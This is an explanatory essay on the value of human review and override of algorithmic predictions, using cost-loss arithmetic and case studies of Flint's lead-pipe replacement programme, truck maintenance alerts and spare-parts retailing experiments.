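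A supervisor can apply this by asking experts how much the algorithm's prediction should change to allow for information it has not used, instead of asking for their own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares the two questions and proves that, in simplified models where people's answers contain random error, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. For the noisy machine, an engineer would first check the list of sensors to confirm that the algorithm has not already used the noise, then say how much the noise adds to the predicted chance of a breakdown.

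### What it is worth to review every recommendation

An organisation rarely knows in advance which machine the engineer will have heard, so it tends to pay for reviews in bulk. For each recommended action, a review is worth on average

(1 − *π*)*hC* − *πf*(*L* − *C*) − *k*

Here *π* is the share of all the model's recommendations that are correct. The reviewer catches a share *h* of the false alarms and wrongly cancels a share *f* of the correct recommendations, and each review costs *k*. Catching a false alarm saves *C*. Cancelling a correct recommendation also saves *C*, but the organisation suffers the loss *L*, so the net damage is *L* − *C*.

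Suppose a model recommends 100 repairs at the same prices as before, with a hit rate of 0.7. A reviewer catches half of the false alarms but wrongly cancels 5% of the right recommendations, and each review costs $50. Cancelling 15 of the 30 needless repairs saves $30,000, but cancelling an average of 3.5 of the 70 necessary ones costs $63,000. The reviews themselves cost $5,000, so reviewing leaves the organisation $38,000 worse off, or $380 per recommendation.

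This reviewer would look good in most audits, since 81% of the cancellations were correct. But one wrongly cancelled repair costs $18,000, as much as cancelling nine false alarms saves, so the cancellations lost money overall. They also fail the cost-loss rule, which keeps a machine in service only if its probability of a fault is below 10%, because 19% of the machines whose repairs were cancelled were faulty. Review breaks even when *f* is about 2%, or roughly 1.4 wrong cancellations per 100 recommendations.

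The table changes one number at a time. All amounts are per recommendation.

| Case | Saved on false alarms | Lost on wrong cancellations | Cost of review | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $300 | $630 | $50 | −$380 |
| Wrong cancellations fall to 2% | $300 | $252 | $50 | −$2 |
| Loss *L* is only $5,000 | $300 | $105 | $50 | +$145 |
| Half of recommendations are false alarms | $500 | $450 | $50 | $0 |
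| 70% are false alarms | $700 | $270 | $50 | +$380 |

With the original error rates, review pays whenever *L* is below about $9,100. It also pays when more than half of the recommendations are false alarms, because the reviewer then has more mistakes to catch and fewer correct recommendations to override by mistake. Review is therefore easiest to justify when the model is poor and the failures are cheap. It can matter most for expensive failures, but only if the reviewer almost never cancels a necessary repair.

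The formula assumes that every repair costs the same, that every neglected fault leads to the full loss, and that the reviewer can only accept or cancel. It also treats *h* and *f* as independent, although a reviewer who cancels more readily will usually raise both. The utility is least likely to know *f*, because cancelled repairs leave little evidence.

Leaving *f* out of the calculation makes review look much more valuable. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes a perfect reviewer, who would be worth $550 per recommendation in the original example. Muric and Minton conclude that if only the number of correct decisions matters, the reviewer should see the cases with scores closest to 0.5. When one error costs more than the other, the best cases to review are those with scores closest to the cost threshold. At these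 prices, a perfect reviewer saves $1,800 on a machine scored at 0.10 and $1,000 on one scored at 0.50, before the cost of the review.

The reviewer could also check machines the model passed over. Adding a repair there gains *L* − *C* if the machine is faulty and wastes *C* if it is sound. Suppose one in 36 is faulty, as among the pipes below the middle threshold in the first section's table, and the reviewer finds half of the faults but wrongly adds repairs for 5% of the sound machines. Each review then gains about $103. At the lowest threshold in that table, only seven in 840 passed-over cases are faulty, and each review loses about $74. Most of the gain at the middle threshold arises only because that threshold is too high for these costs.

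Reviewers may not do this arithmetic. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts. The test counted each lookup as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the researchers told the model the true rate, it checked more as the rate rose, and at 2% it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. This isn't direct evidence about people, and engineers are seldom told the true error rate.

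### Paying for an inspection first

The engineer who hears the noise could also have the machine inspected before deciding whether to repair it. Suppose a technician can open the housing for $250 and see for certain whether there is a fault. Only faulty machines then need the $2,000 repair, so the average cost is $250 plus *p* × $2,000, where *p* is the probability of a fault. At *p* = 0.21, that is about $670, compared with $2,000 for repairing at once. Overriding the model was better than following it, but inspecting first is better still.

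If *i* is the price of a perfect inspection, it pays when

*i*/(*L* − *C*) < *p* < 1 − *i*/*C*

An inspection isn't worth its cost if the probability of a fault is below the lower limit, where a fault is too unlikely, or above the upper limit, where the crew might as well start work without inspecting first. At the prices here, the limits are 1.4% and 87.5%, so an inspection would be worth its cost for most machines about which there is real doubt.

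*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a pair of limits like these for medicine. It also accounts for the test's risks and errors, which can change the limits considerably. If the technician overlooks one fault in five, the upper limit falls from 87.5% to about 31%. After a confident recommendation, it is then better to repair the machine without inspecting it, because an inspection would too often miss a fault and the machine would go back to work.

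Engineers call this calculation the value of information. They compare the expected cost of the best decision made without the inspection with the expected cost when they decide after seeing its result. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), on non-destructive methods of examining structures, notes that an inspection is valuable only if it can change the action. If the depot will replace the part whatever the technician finds, it gains nothing by spending the $250.

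*Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) gives an example in which replacing a structure costs a tenth as much as its failure, the same ratio as for the machine. If a measurement of the structure's strength is favourable enough, the owner should leave it in place. The measurement can therefore be worth paying for, as long as its price is no more than the amount by which it lowers the expected cost.

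An inspection also has to be able to find the damage. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023) discusses a bridge belonging to the Italian motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia. Measuring the damage in its cables would have revealed an important reason for its reduced reliability, but an earlier attempt to do so had failed. The analysis suggests that learning about the bridge's materials was probably worth more than fitting more sensors.

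Inspections take time as well as money, and the calculation assumes that the equipment won't fail before the technician arrives. That is reasonable for a slowly corroding pipe but much less so for a bearing that is already grinding.

### The costs that reviewers face themselves

All of these calculations use the organisation's costs. A reviewer may face quite different costs, and if they respond sensibly to those, they will use the wrong threshold for the organisation. Harris and Yellen make this point about truck technicians, whose choices may reflect the costs they perceive rather than those the firm pays. There is less research on such incentives than on how people combine evidence, so the dollar examples below only illustrate the arithmetic.

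People usually assign blame for failures they can see. Suppose an engineer treats the blame for a breakdown after a cancelled repair as equal to a further $20,000 loss to the firm, and expects no criticism for a needless repair. The engineer's personal threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If private information lowers the chance of a fault to 0.07, the firm would want the repair cancelled, but the engineer lets it go ahead.

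The model can also shield a technician from blame. Harris and Yellen suggest that a technician who used to repair too much out of caution might become less cautious once the tool arrives, because the lack of an alert gives "cover" if the truck breaks down. They raise this conjecture in a footnote and did not test it. If it is right, fear of blame pushes reviewers to repair when the system raises an alert and to hold back when it doesn't. The fleet they studied had tried to align its technicians' interests with its own through awards for vehicle performance. Harris and Yellen had no details of the scheme and allow that it may not work perfectly.

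*Separate budgets* can raise the threshold instead. If the maintenance department pays the full $2,000 for a repair but only $5,000 of the cost of a breakdown, and the operations department pays the rest, the maintenance department's threshold is 0.40. Its manager will reject the repair for the noisy machine, whose probability of breakdown is 0.21. This saves the department money but loses the organisation about $2,140 on average. The manager needs no private information to do this, and an analyst looking at the override log could easily mistake it for expert judgment.

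Repairs use crew capacity, which is a cost even though it isn't invoiced. Harris and Yellen count the limits on each workshop's capacity among the costs of a repair, because a truck in the bay keeps another one out. If a repair would displace a job with an expected benefit of $3,000, the repair effectively costs $5,000 and the threshold rises to 0.25, so the engineer should let the noisy machine wait. A scheduler who knows the state of the queue can make this adjustment, which is beyond a classifier that predicts only breakdowns.

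Scarce crews also make review more valuable. When each cancelled false alarm frees a crew slot worth $3,000, the reviewer in the original example goes from losing $380 per recommendation to gaining $175, even though their judgment has not improved.

Contracts that pay per job give the contractor a reason to accept every recommendation. A firm that earns $500 profit on each excavation loses $500 whenever it reports that one is unnecessary. If the same firm reviews the recommendations, the utility should expect it to catch few false alarms. A fixed annual fee gives the contractor a reason to reject recommendations instead, since each cancelled job saves it money, and the utility may not discover the neglected faults until the contract has ended.

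A model's supplier also has interests that can shape its recommendations. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) analyses a provider that sees a calibrated score, chooses what advice to send, and shares the losses from errors with a human who can pay for a review. The advice that suits the provider best omits some of the detail in the score. The provider tailors it to the points where the human would start or stop paying for reviews, and can give the same advice in cases that call for opposite actions. The result is theoretical, but it gives a utility a reason to ask for the scores as well as the recommendations.

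Justifying an override takes effort, which usually falls on the reviewer alone. Repairing the noisy machine saves the firm about $2,140 on average, while the engineer gets an hour of forms and perhaps an awkward call from a supervisor. Accepting the recommendation takes one click. Time pressure makes accepting more tempting. Schechtman and colleagues cite work by Snyder and colleagues, who found that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures their throughput. This is a design principle, not an experimental result, but a planner with a target of 60 cases a day does finish fewer cases when overrides take up time.

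Even so, requiring a written reason can help if it discourages weak overrides more than strong ones, lowering *f* proportionally more than *h*. In the original example, suppose the requirement reduces the share of false alarms caught from 50% to 35% and the share of wrong cancellations from 5% to 1%. Review then gains $34 per recommendation instead of losing $380. The same requirement would do harm where cancellations are already almost always right, because it would mostly discourage good ones.

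## How Flint set aside a model's ranking of lead pipes

At the start of 2018, researchers had a model's score for every address in Flint, but the city's new contractor did much of its digging where the scores were low. Crews checked more than 10,000 homes that year and found hazardous service lines (those containing lead or galvanised steel) at about 15% of them. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) presents the year as a warning about ignoring data, while city officials describe it as a refusal to leave anybody out.

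The case is unusually useful as evidence because crews eventually dug up almost every line in the city, revealing most of the outcomes that a utility normally never sees.

### Unreliable records and a useful model

Flint's water crisis began in April 2014, when a state-appointed manager switched the city's supply to the Flint River to save money. Nobody treated the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and carried lead to the taps. In early 2016 the city set up a pipe replacement programme, FAST Start, under Michael McDaniel, a National Guard general. He had money to replace pipes but no reliable way to find the ones that needed replacing.

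The city's records consisted of tens of thousands of handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. Some entries, such as "Copper/Lead", listed two materials without saying which part of the line each described. Abernethy and colleagues compared the records with later inspections of the pipes. A quarter of the 1,489 homes listed as copper had another material in at least one section. Materials other than copper were more common in homes with no known material on record (93%) than in the 84 homes listed as lead (71%). Crews had not picked these homes at random, so the percentages don't describe the whole city. The researchers continued to use the records as one piece of evidence among many.

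The first digs also misled people, because staff chose homes with high lead readings, small children, pregnant women or elderly residents. In autumn 2016, 165 of the first 171 excavations found lead in the public section of the line. The researchers then estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing. The final count was under 13,000, although the estimate also had to allow for Flint's many vacant homes.

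The model did better at telling one home from another. In a test on 1,606 homes held back from training, it classified 91.6% correctly. Calling every line hazardous would have scored about 78%, the hazardous share among the lines examined so far. The model missed 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two rates, but only this reading fits its other figures.) Crews had already visited all the test homes, so the result is weak evidence about parts of the city where they hadn't worked.

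### How officials used the ranking in 2016 and 2017

The model influenced inspections the most. FAST Start gave the researchers wide discretion over which homes the hydrovac trucks visited. The city council had to oversee full excavations, and Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that their model affected those less. McDaniel worked in small zones and gave weight to households with young children or elderly people. His team still generally followed the model's predictions, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

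By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, about 70%. Schwartz usually gives a higher figure, 80% to 82%, which counts only the visits where a crew intended to replace the line.

The researchers also simulated the same period with their algorithm choosing the homes. The hit rate on replacement visits rose from 81% to 98%, and the cost of each successful replacement fell from $5,818 to $5,196. The gap does not measure the officials' mistakes, because the simulation left out the time crews spend moving between homes, and a house with a baby in it may deserve an early visit even if it is less likely to have lead pipes.

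### A new contractor and a new rule

McDaniel's contract ended in October 2017. The city did not sign its $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, until 28 December, so the two teams never overlapped. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, said the company had only a "heat map" of the city, but Schwartz said his team had offered the score for every address and that Wong left five of his emails unanswered between January and May 2018.

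In a sworn statement that year, Wong wrote that he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what decades-old buried pipes were made of. He put the consulting fees for a sound predictive model at up to $350,000, which the city did not have. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes' dangerous lead pipes* points out that the statement's appendix included a map based on the university's predictions. Avoiding about 117 needless excavations, at $3,000 each, would have covered the $350,000.

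Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every council ward. Wong explained that the administration did not want to tell a councillor why nobody was digging in their ward. AECOM drew up ten zones across the city and began with 600 addresses in each. It planned to check them by hydrovac first and send excavation crews only to the hazardous lines.

That plan failed in the summer, when plumbers found lead in lines that inspectors had identified as copper. Weaver (2018) told the state that a hydrovac hole, 12 to 18 inches across, would not expose a splice further along the pipe. A line could be copper at the kerb and in the basement with an old section of lead in between. State officials still preferred the hydrovac. WNMU-FM's *Flint mayor wants state to stop Hydrovac inspections* (2018) reports that they accused the city of wasting money on trenches. Weaver chose trenches and ordered crews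 to dig them at every house on the blocks they visited.

Her objection to the hydrovac rested on the kind of fact a model lacks, and it may have meant that some of the model's training data were wrong. But it was not a reason to abandon the ranking, because the order of the list matters more when each check costs thousands of dollars instead of $300.

The programme's incentives also favoured digging more holes over finding lead pipes. In March 2017 the city and state had settled a lawsuit by residents and campaign groups, and the settlement at first required excavations at 18,000 homes, with replacement wherever crews found lead or galvanised steel. A hole that revealed copper counted towards the target. The state reimbursed the contractors, so needless digs cost the city little until the state said it would suspend payments. In December 2018 Weaver announced that the programme had passed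 18,000 homes. Allen Overton, a pastor whose group was among the plaintiffs, replied that the lead removed mattered, "not the number of holes dug".

### Where the crews dug

Crews had explored 10,531 properties in 2018 by mid-December and found 1,567 hazardous lines. Webb and colleagues compared the digging in each precinct with the model's predictions from before 2018. The first five rows of the table show the precincts with the most excavations, and the last five show those where the model predicted the most lead.

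| Voting precinct | Excavations in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | – |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | – |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

Crews dug 1,565 holes in the first group and 74 in the second. Precinct 48 fits the pattern poorly because its 35% figure is close to the share of hazardous lines eventually found across the city, but the other four precincts were clearly bad places to look for lead.

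The model's ranking was more accurate than its probabilities. The probabilities implied about 300 hazardous lines among the 1,565 excavations in the precincts with the most digging, but crews found roughly 130. The ranking would have sent crews to other precincts first, and the few digs in the top-ranked precincts nearly all found lead. Ward totals show the same pattern. From January to August, crews found lead at 156 of the 163 homes they excavated in the Fifth Ward and at 46 of 1,220 in the Second Ward.

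### What a low hit rate costs

To replace *N* hazardous lines at a hit rate of *r*, crews must dig *N*/*r* holes. Of these, *N*/*r* − *N* reveal a safe pipe. Webb and colleagues use contractor payments of $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a fruitless excavation, slightly more than the $2,500 in the earlier paper. The total cost is therefore

*C* = 5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1)

At a hit rate of 0.80, crews make an average of 0.25 wasted excavations per replacement, and each replacement costs $5,750. At 0.15, they make an average of 5.67 wasted excavations, which add $17,000 and bring the cost to $22,000. Replacing the 1,567 lines found in 2018 would cost about $9 million at the higher hit rate and $34 million at the lower one.

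The second total is probably higher than what Flint spent, because some of that year's early checks were hydrovac holes. If crews had chosen homes just as badly but checked each with a $300 hydrovac hole, a hit rate of 0.15 would have meant 6.67 holes per hazardous line, or $2,000, and each replacement would have cost $7,000. Cheap inspection would have limited the cost of a poor ranking, but Flint gave up both the model's ranking and the hydrovac inspections in the same year.

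### Back to the list, and on to 2026

In February 2019 the parties to the lawsuit agreed to return to the model, and the court adopted the change in March. The *Flint Safe Water Case Update* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the plaintiffs, describes a list of up to 5,200 addresses with the highest probabilities. With few exceptions, the city had to finish these before digging anywhere else.

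Flint did not keep strictly to the list. *MLive*, a summary of a local news story by BlueConduit, the company that now sells the model, gives a 2019 hit rate of 64% at listed homes and 3% at others. Combined with the year's totals of 1,413 replacements from 3,863 checks, those rates imply that about 1,700 checks were at unlisted homes, though a few of these may have come before the agreement. The difference between listed and unlisted homes is better evidence for the model than the fall from 2017 to 2018, because both groups were in the same programme in the same year.

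The work then took seven more years. The pandemic interrupted it, the city missed a series of deadlines, and in March 2024 the court found Flint in contempt for failing to comply with an earlier order. The state took over that year and finished the work under the settlement in July 2025. By then, about 500 more lead lines had turned up. The settlement had not covered vacant homes, and owners could refuse a replacement.

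Flint removed its last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department (EGLE). The statement puts the cost at roughly $140 million. City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* lists about 31,930 excavated addresses: 11,600 where crews replaced the line, 1,380 where they disconnected it, and 18,950 with copper throughout.

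These totals confirm the city's claim that no more than 18,000 lines needed replacing, which the plaintiffs disputed in 2018. Wong, who supported the claim in his sworn statement, was right about the number even though his crews were looking in the wrong places.

### How much the ranking would have saved

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz were evaluating their own model. Abernethy and Schwartz had founded BlueConduit by the time the paper appeared, and NRDC, which was suing the city, had asked for the analysis of the 2018 digs. Bias is unlikely to have affected the main figures much, though, because the predictions predate the excavations and the settlement made the results public. The City of Flint itself counted 1,445 hazardous lines at 8,846 homes during 2018, or 16%.

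The 80% benchmark is more open to question. The final totals suggest that about 5,400 of the lines Flint later replaced were still in the ground at the end of 2017, so even a perfect list would have run out of them about halfway through the 10,531 checks of 2018. Some decline from 80% was therefore inevitable, and the 2017 crews had also worked in the areas where lead was most common.

AECOM's crews had a lower hit rate than the 20% to 23% that picking at random from the remaining addresses would have given. The range depends on whether one uses the court's totals from October 2020 or the final ones. Spliced lines that the hydrovac missed may explain a little of the shortfall. Crews would have needed about 2,450 checks, less than a quarter of the number they made, to find the year's 1,567 lines at 64%, the 2019 hit rate for listed homes.

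There is a bigger difficulty with the cost function. It assumes that the city stops digging once it has found the lead, whereas Weaver wanted to check every active account, and the parties later extended the settlement to all of the estimated 28,400 eligible homes. If crews must open every hole eventually, the order has no effect on how many are fruitless. Over the whole programme the hit rate was 36%, for which the formula gives about $10,300 per replacement, whichever homes came first. (The reported $140 million works out at about $12,000.)

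The ranking could still save time. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, Schwartz accepted the aim of checking every line and asked which few hundred homes anyone would choose to visit next month. If crews reach a lead line in the first year instead of the third, the people drinking from it face two fewer years of risk. The dollar figures omit this benefit, which is the strongest argument for the model in a city determined to check every line.

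Digging whole blocks may also have been practical, since a crew already on a street wouldn't have to come back. That would justify uncovering some copper lines in a neighbourhood full of lead, but it does not explain 1,220 visits to the Second Ward.

### The households a ranking passes over

Weaver said residents complained to her, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." Wong thought people would never accept being told to trust a computer model. Residents had reason to be wary, because officials had told them the water was safe while it was poisoning them. Weaver later said that residents distrusted the government more than the model.

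She was also right that a ranking leaves people out. At the 3% rate for unlisted homes, stopping at the end of the list would leave 300 hazardous lines among every 10,000 homes skipped. The thousands of families who learned in 2018 that their pipes were copper also benefited from knowing, and the cost function does not include that benefit.

However, Abernethy and colleagues found that older and cheaper homes were more likely to have lead, so spreading the work evenly across wards drew crews away from the areas with most of the danger. Whether this was fair depends on what the city meant to distribute evenly. Every ward got excavations, but households in the Fifth Ward were much less likely to get one, even though they were far more likely to need it.

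The 2019 agreement handled this better by preserving the right to an excavation for everyone eligible and using the model only to set the order. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes a public map, added by the plaintiffs and the researchers in 2020, on which residents could look up the known or likely material of their own line. It is unclear how much trust these measures restored. After the court-ordered work ended, Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026) reported that many residents still distrusted the water, despite a decade of tests within the legal limits.

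### Two neighbourhoods the city wanted to skip

AECOM's managers chose homes by ward and by block instead of going through the ranking and striking out homes they knew something about, so their record is not a test of expert review. The good results of 2017 don't measure the value of review alone either, because they combine the model's suggestions with whatever McDaniel's team changed.

The closest Flint came to an expert override was in 2020, when the city refused to excavate in University Park and Smith Village. Officials argued that the homes dated from the 1990s or later and almost certainly had copper lines. The model predicted that 48 of the 180 addresses had lead or galvanised steel. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) sets out evidence for both positions. Crews had found lead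 at only two of 100 homes elsewhere that records dated to 2000 or later, but three of the eight lines already excavated in the two neighbourhoods had needed replacing.

The city's reason was also weaker than it seemed, because a home's age was already one of the model's most informative inputs. Officials who cited age again were largely counting the same evidence twice. A record of what builders had installed would have been better evidence, but the city's files showed only what contractors had planned, and some streets had no records at all.

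Judge David Lawson ordered the excavations without deciding whether the officials or the model had made the better prediction. He wrote that, under the settlement, the likelihood of finding lead affected only "the question of priority", and a physical check was the only accepted proof. He issued the order before crews dug at those 180 homes, so it is not evidence of whose estimate was better there.

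## Overrides in vehicle maintenance and spare parts

Truck workshops and spare-parts retailers are more direct tests of expert review than Flint was, because their staff decide case by case with a model's output in front of them. In two field experiments in spare-parts retailing, staff overrides lowered profit by 5.77% in one and raised it by 4.92% in the other. A study of truck repairs estimated that technicians came close to the best decisions available, even though they did not make prompt repairs in response to most of a model's alerts.

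### Truck alerts built from familiar data

Harris and Yellen studied several hundred technicians who maintain the heavy-duty trucks of a large American consumer-goods company. Each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, and each truck typically produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and ten fault codes a day. A fault code is a warning that the onboard computer issues by a fixed rule, for example when the air entering the turbocharger is too hot. According to the technicians, a very large share of these codes are false alarms.

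In March 2020 the company bought a tool that turns the measurements and codes into alerts about particular faults, such as a coolant leak or an overheating engine. Technicians could already see all of the underlying data, so the tool only made it easier to use. The alerts don't account for costs, so a technician still has to consider whether the part is in stock and whether the workshop has room.

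Fleet managers classed each type of alert as high or medium severity. High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of the breakdowns that occurred after the tool arrived, and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without a breakdown. About 1.7% of truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week) had a breakdown, so these rates imply that roughly one high-severity alert in seven preceded a breakdown. The underlying risk was higher, because some alerts led to repairs that prevented a breakdown.

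Harris and Yellen compared the six months before the tool arrived with a 20-month period that began a year after its arrival. Technicians had always reacted to bad readings, so counting repairs after alerts would not have isolated the tool's effect. Harris and Yellen trained a second model to work out when the tool *would* have raised an alert in the first period. In those weeks, the chance of a repair was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the week before. In the second period, when technicians could see the alerts, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of a high-severity alert on same-week repairs, and it is large compared with the average weekly repair rate of 10.5%.

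When a truck had a high-severity alert, technicians repaired it that week only 36.6% of the time. The published rates imply that about nine in ten repairs took place in weeks when the truck had no high-severity alert, although medium-severity alerts may have prompted some of them.

### Separating beliefs from costs

A technician who ignores an alert may have overlooked it or may have a good reason to wait, and fleet totals don't show which. Technicians repaired a given truck in 10.8% of weeks before the tool was introduced and 10.5% after, while breakdowns went from 1.4% of weeks to 1.7%. Neither change is statistically significant.

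However, the pandemic began between the two periods, and repairs became more expensive. The average work order cost $128 more, an increase of about a fifth, and workshops had 12% more open jobs per truck. To isolate the tool's effect, Harris and Yellen had to estimate how technicians would have behaved with the tool at the old costs.

Their model applies the cost-loss rule, under which a technician repairs a truck when the perceived risk of a breakdown, *p*, exceeds the cost ratio *C*/*L*. A technician who leaves a truck alone may think it is safe or may think the repair is too expensive, and the choice alone is not enough to tell which.

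The researchers separated the two explanations by using data that should bear on only one of them. A long queue at the workshop makes a repair more costly but is unrelated to the state of the engine. Fault codes and sensor readings carry information about the engine. They can also affect the price of the repair, but the company's accounts record that. The researchers could therefore infer how technicians respond to costs from how repairs vary with the queue, and what technicians believe about risk from how repairs vary with the fault codes and readings.

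In its simplest form, the model is

P(repair) = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*(*r* − *g*)))

Here *r* is the technician's perceived risk of a breakdown and *g* is the cost ratio that the researchers can estimate from the data. These two numbers largely determine the choice when *θ* is high, but unrecorded costs, such as those of a missing part, often decide it when *θ* is low. The full version also accounts for the option of waiting.

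These estimates help explain why the repair rate hardly moved. The average cost ratio rose from 0.091 to 0.115, which alone would have reduced repairs. But *θ* fell from 25.4 to 17.9, so costs varied more and repairs were unusually cheap in more weeks. For a truck with a perceived risk of 1.5%, the formula gives a 13% chance of repair at the first period's costs and 14% at the second's. The change in costs could therefore have hidden a drop in needless repairs.

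### Better predictions and fewer needless repairs

Harris and Yellen measured the quality of the technicians' beliefs by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the technician considered a randomly chosen truck-week with a breakdown riskier than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The technicians' AUC rose from 0.598 before the tool to 0.704 with it. A machine-learning model that the researchers trained on the truck data reached 0.779, so the technicians closed 59% of the gap between their earlier score and the model's. AUC depends only on how technicians rank the trucks by risk, but the size of their risk estimates also matched the actual risk much better with the tool.

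The researchers then simulated 500,000 truck-years with each set of beliefs, keeping costs as they were before the tool. With the tool, technicians spent about $300 less per truck per year on repairs and about $60 more on breakdowns, a net saving of $240. Perfect knowledge of the benchmark risk would have saved another $43, so the tool achieved 85% of the possible saving. These amounts assume that a breakdown costs $5,000. They double at $10,000, the top of the range that company staff considered reasonable, so the published estimate is $240 to $480.

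Managers had bought the tool to find trucks that were about to fail, but in the simulation it was more useful for identifying trucks that weren't. Without it, technicians overestimated the risk of failure by ten percentage points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks, which led some to order expensive repairs. With it, such mistakes almost disappeared. The share of truck-weeks with a wrong decision fell from 4.3% to 1.5%, and most of the remaining mistakes were close calls that cost little. Technicians could therefore achieve 85% of the possible savings while closing only 59% of the gap in prediction.

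### What the truck estimate depends on

The model assumes that technicians know nothing about breakdown risk beyond what the data contain. Harris and Yellen justify this by the amount of data each truck produces. But if a technician hears a noise that no sensor recorded and repairs the truck, the model treats the repair as one that happened to be cheap. The study therefore cannot measure technicians' private information about faults, which is what most defenders of expert review have in mind.

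It does allow for private information about *costs*, which can justify ignoring even an ideal alert, or repairing a truck without one.

The finding that technicians used this discretion well results partly from the method itself. In the analysis, a technician who skipped a repair out of carelessness unrelated to the truck's readings would look the same as one who faced an expensive repair.

The dollar figures have a similar weakness, because the model estimates unrecorded costs from technicians' choices. If technicians worry about blame more than the company would like, the model still counts their caution as a cost. The $240 does not appear in the company's books, and it covers only repairs and breakdowns, not the price of the tool.

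There was also no comparison group working without the tool in the second period, so the technicians' predictions may have improved for other reasons, such as experience or changes in staff. The 18-point response is better evidence that the alerts changed behaviour, since it concerns the particular weeks when an alert appeared.

The study's estimates have changed between versions. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization* (June 2023), used a neural network to estimate the technicians' beliefs and found that the tool narrowed the gap between actual and optimal costs by 79%. In an October abstract, Harris (2023) estimated the saving at $343 to $686 and the scope for further savings at only 5%. The figures of $240 to $480 and 85% date from January 2024. The abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Productivity and Competition Effects of AI* (2025)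 repeats them, and Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper that July. The tool helped in every version, but the estimated saving has differed by more than 40%.

### Keeping parts that an algorithm would drop

Merchants at an American car-parts retailer had more obvious sources of private information. They decide which parts each store stocks, and the retailer gave them an algorithm that flagged poor sellers for removal. The algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept those parts on the shelves.

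In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested whether the merchants were right. According to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

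This design largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the retailer could keep a part in one store and remove it in another, then compare the profits.

The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but their effect depended strongly on the age of the product. They raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which were new to the market, and lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

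Kesavan and Kushwaha think overrides helped with new parts because the algorithm had no sales history to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, so the retailer has little data of its own on demand. The manufacturers that supply the dealers know much more, and the researchers learned in interviews that merchants talk to these manufacturers all the time. Once a part has been selling for years, the algorithm has a record to work from and the merchant has less to add. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment varied only whether overrides took effect, so it cannot show that conversations with suppliers caused the gain.

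### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In the second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could instead change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used its own forecast. Letting the merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average.

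The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, which also offers an unusually direct answer to whether experts add information or noise. Let *ε* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *η* the change that a merchant makes to it. The variance of the error after the change is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*)

Any change adds its own variance, var(*η*), to the forecast error. It improves the forecast only if it tends to offset the algorithm's error, with a negative covariance large enough to outweigh the added variance. Even a merchant with real private information can therefore make the forecast worse by adjusting too much or too often.

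In the experiment, var(*η*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The adjustments therefore added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130 (twice the covariance), a net reduction of about 1,768. These figures also imply that when a merchant raised a forecast by ten units, the algorithm had on average been about 8.7 units too low. The merchants overshot slightly, but scaling down all their changes would have improved the forecasts very little.

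New products again benefited the most. When merchants adjusted the forecasts, the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage products and from 2.26 to 2.25 for established products.

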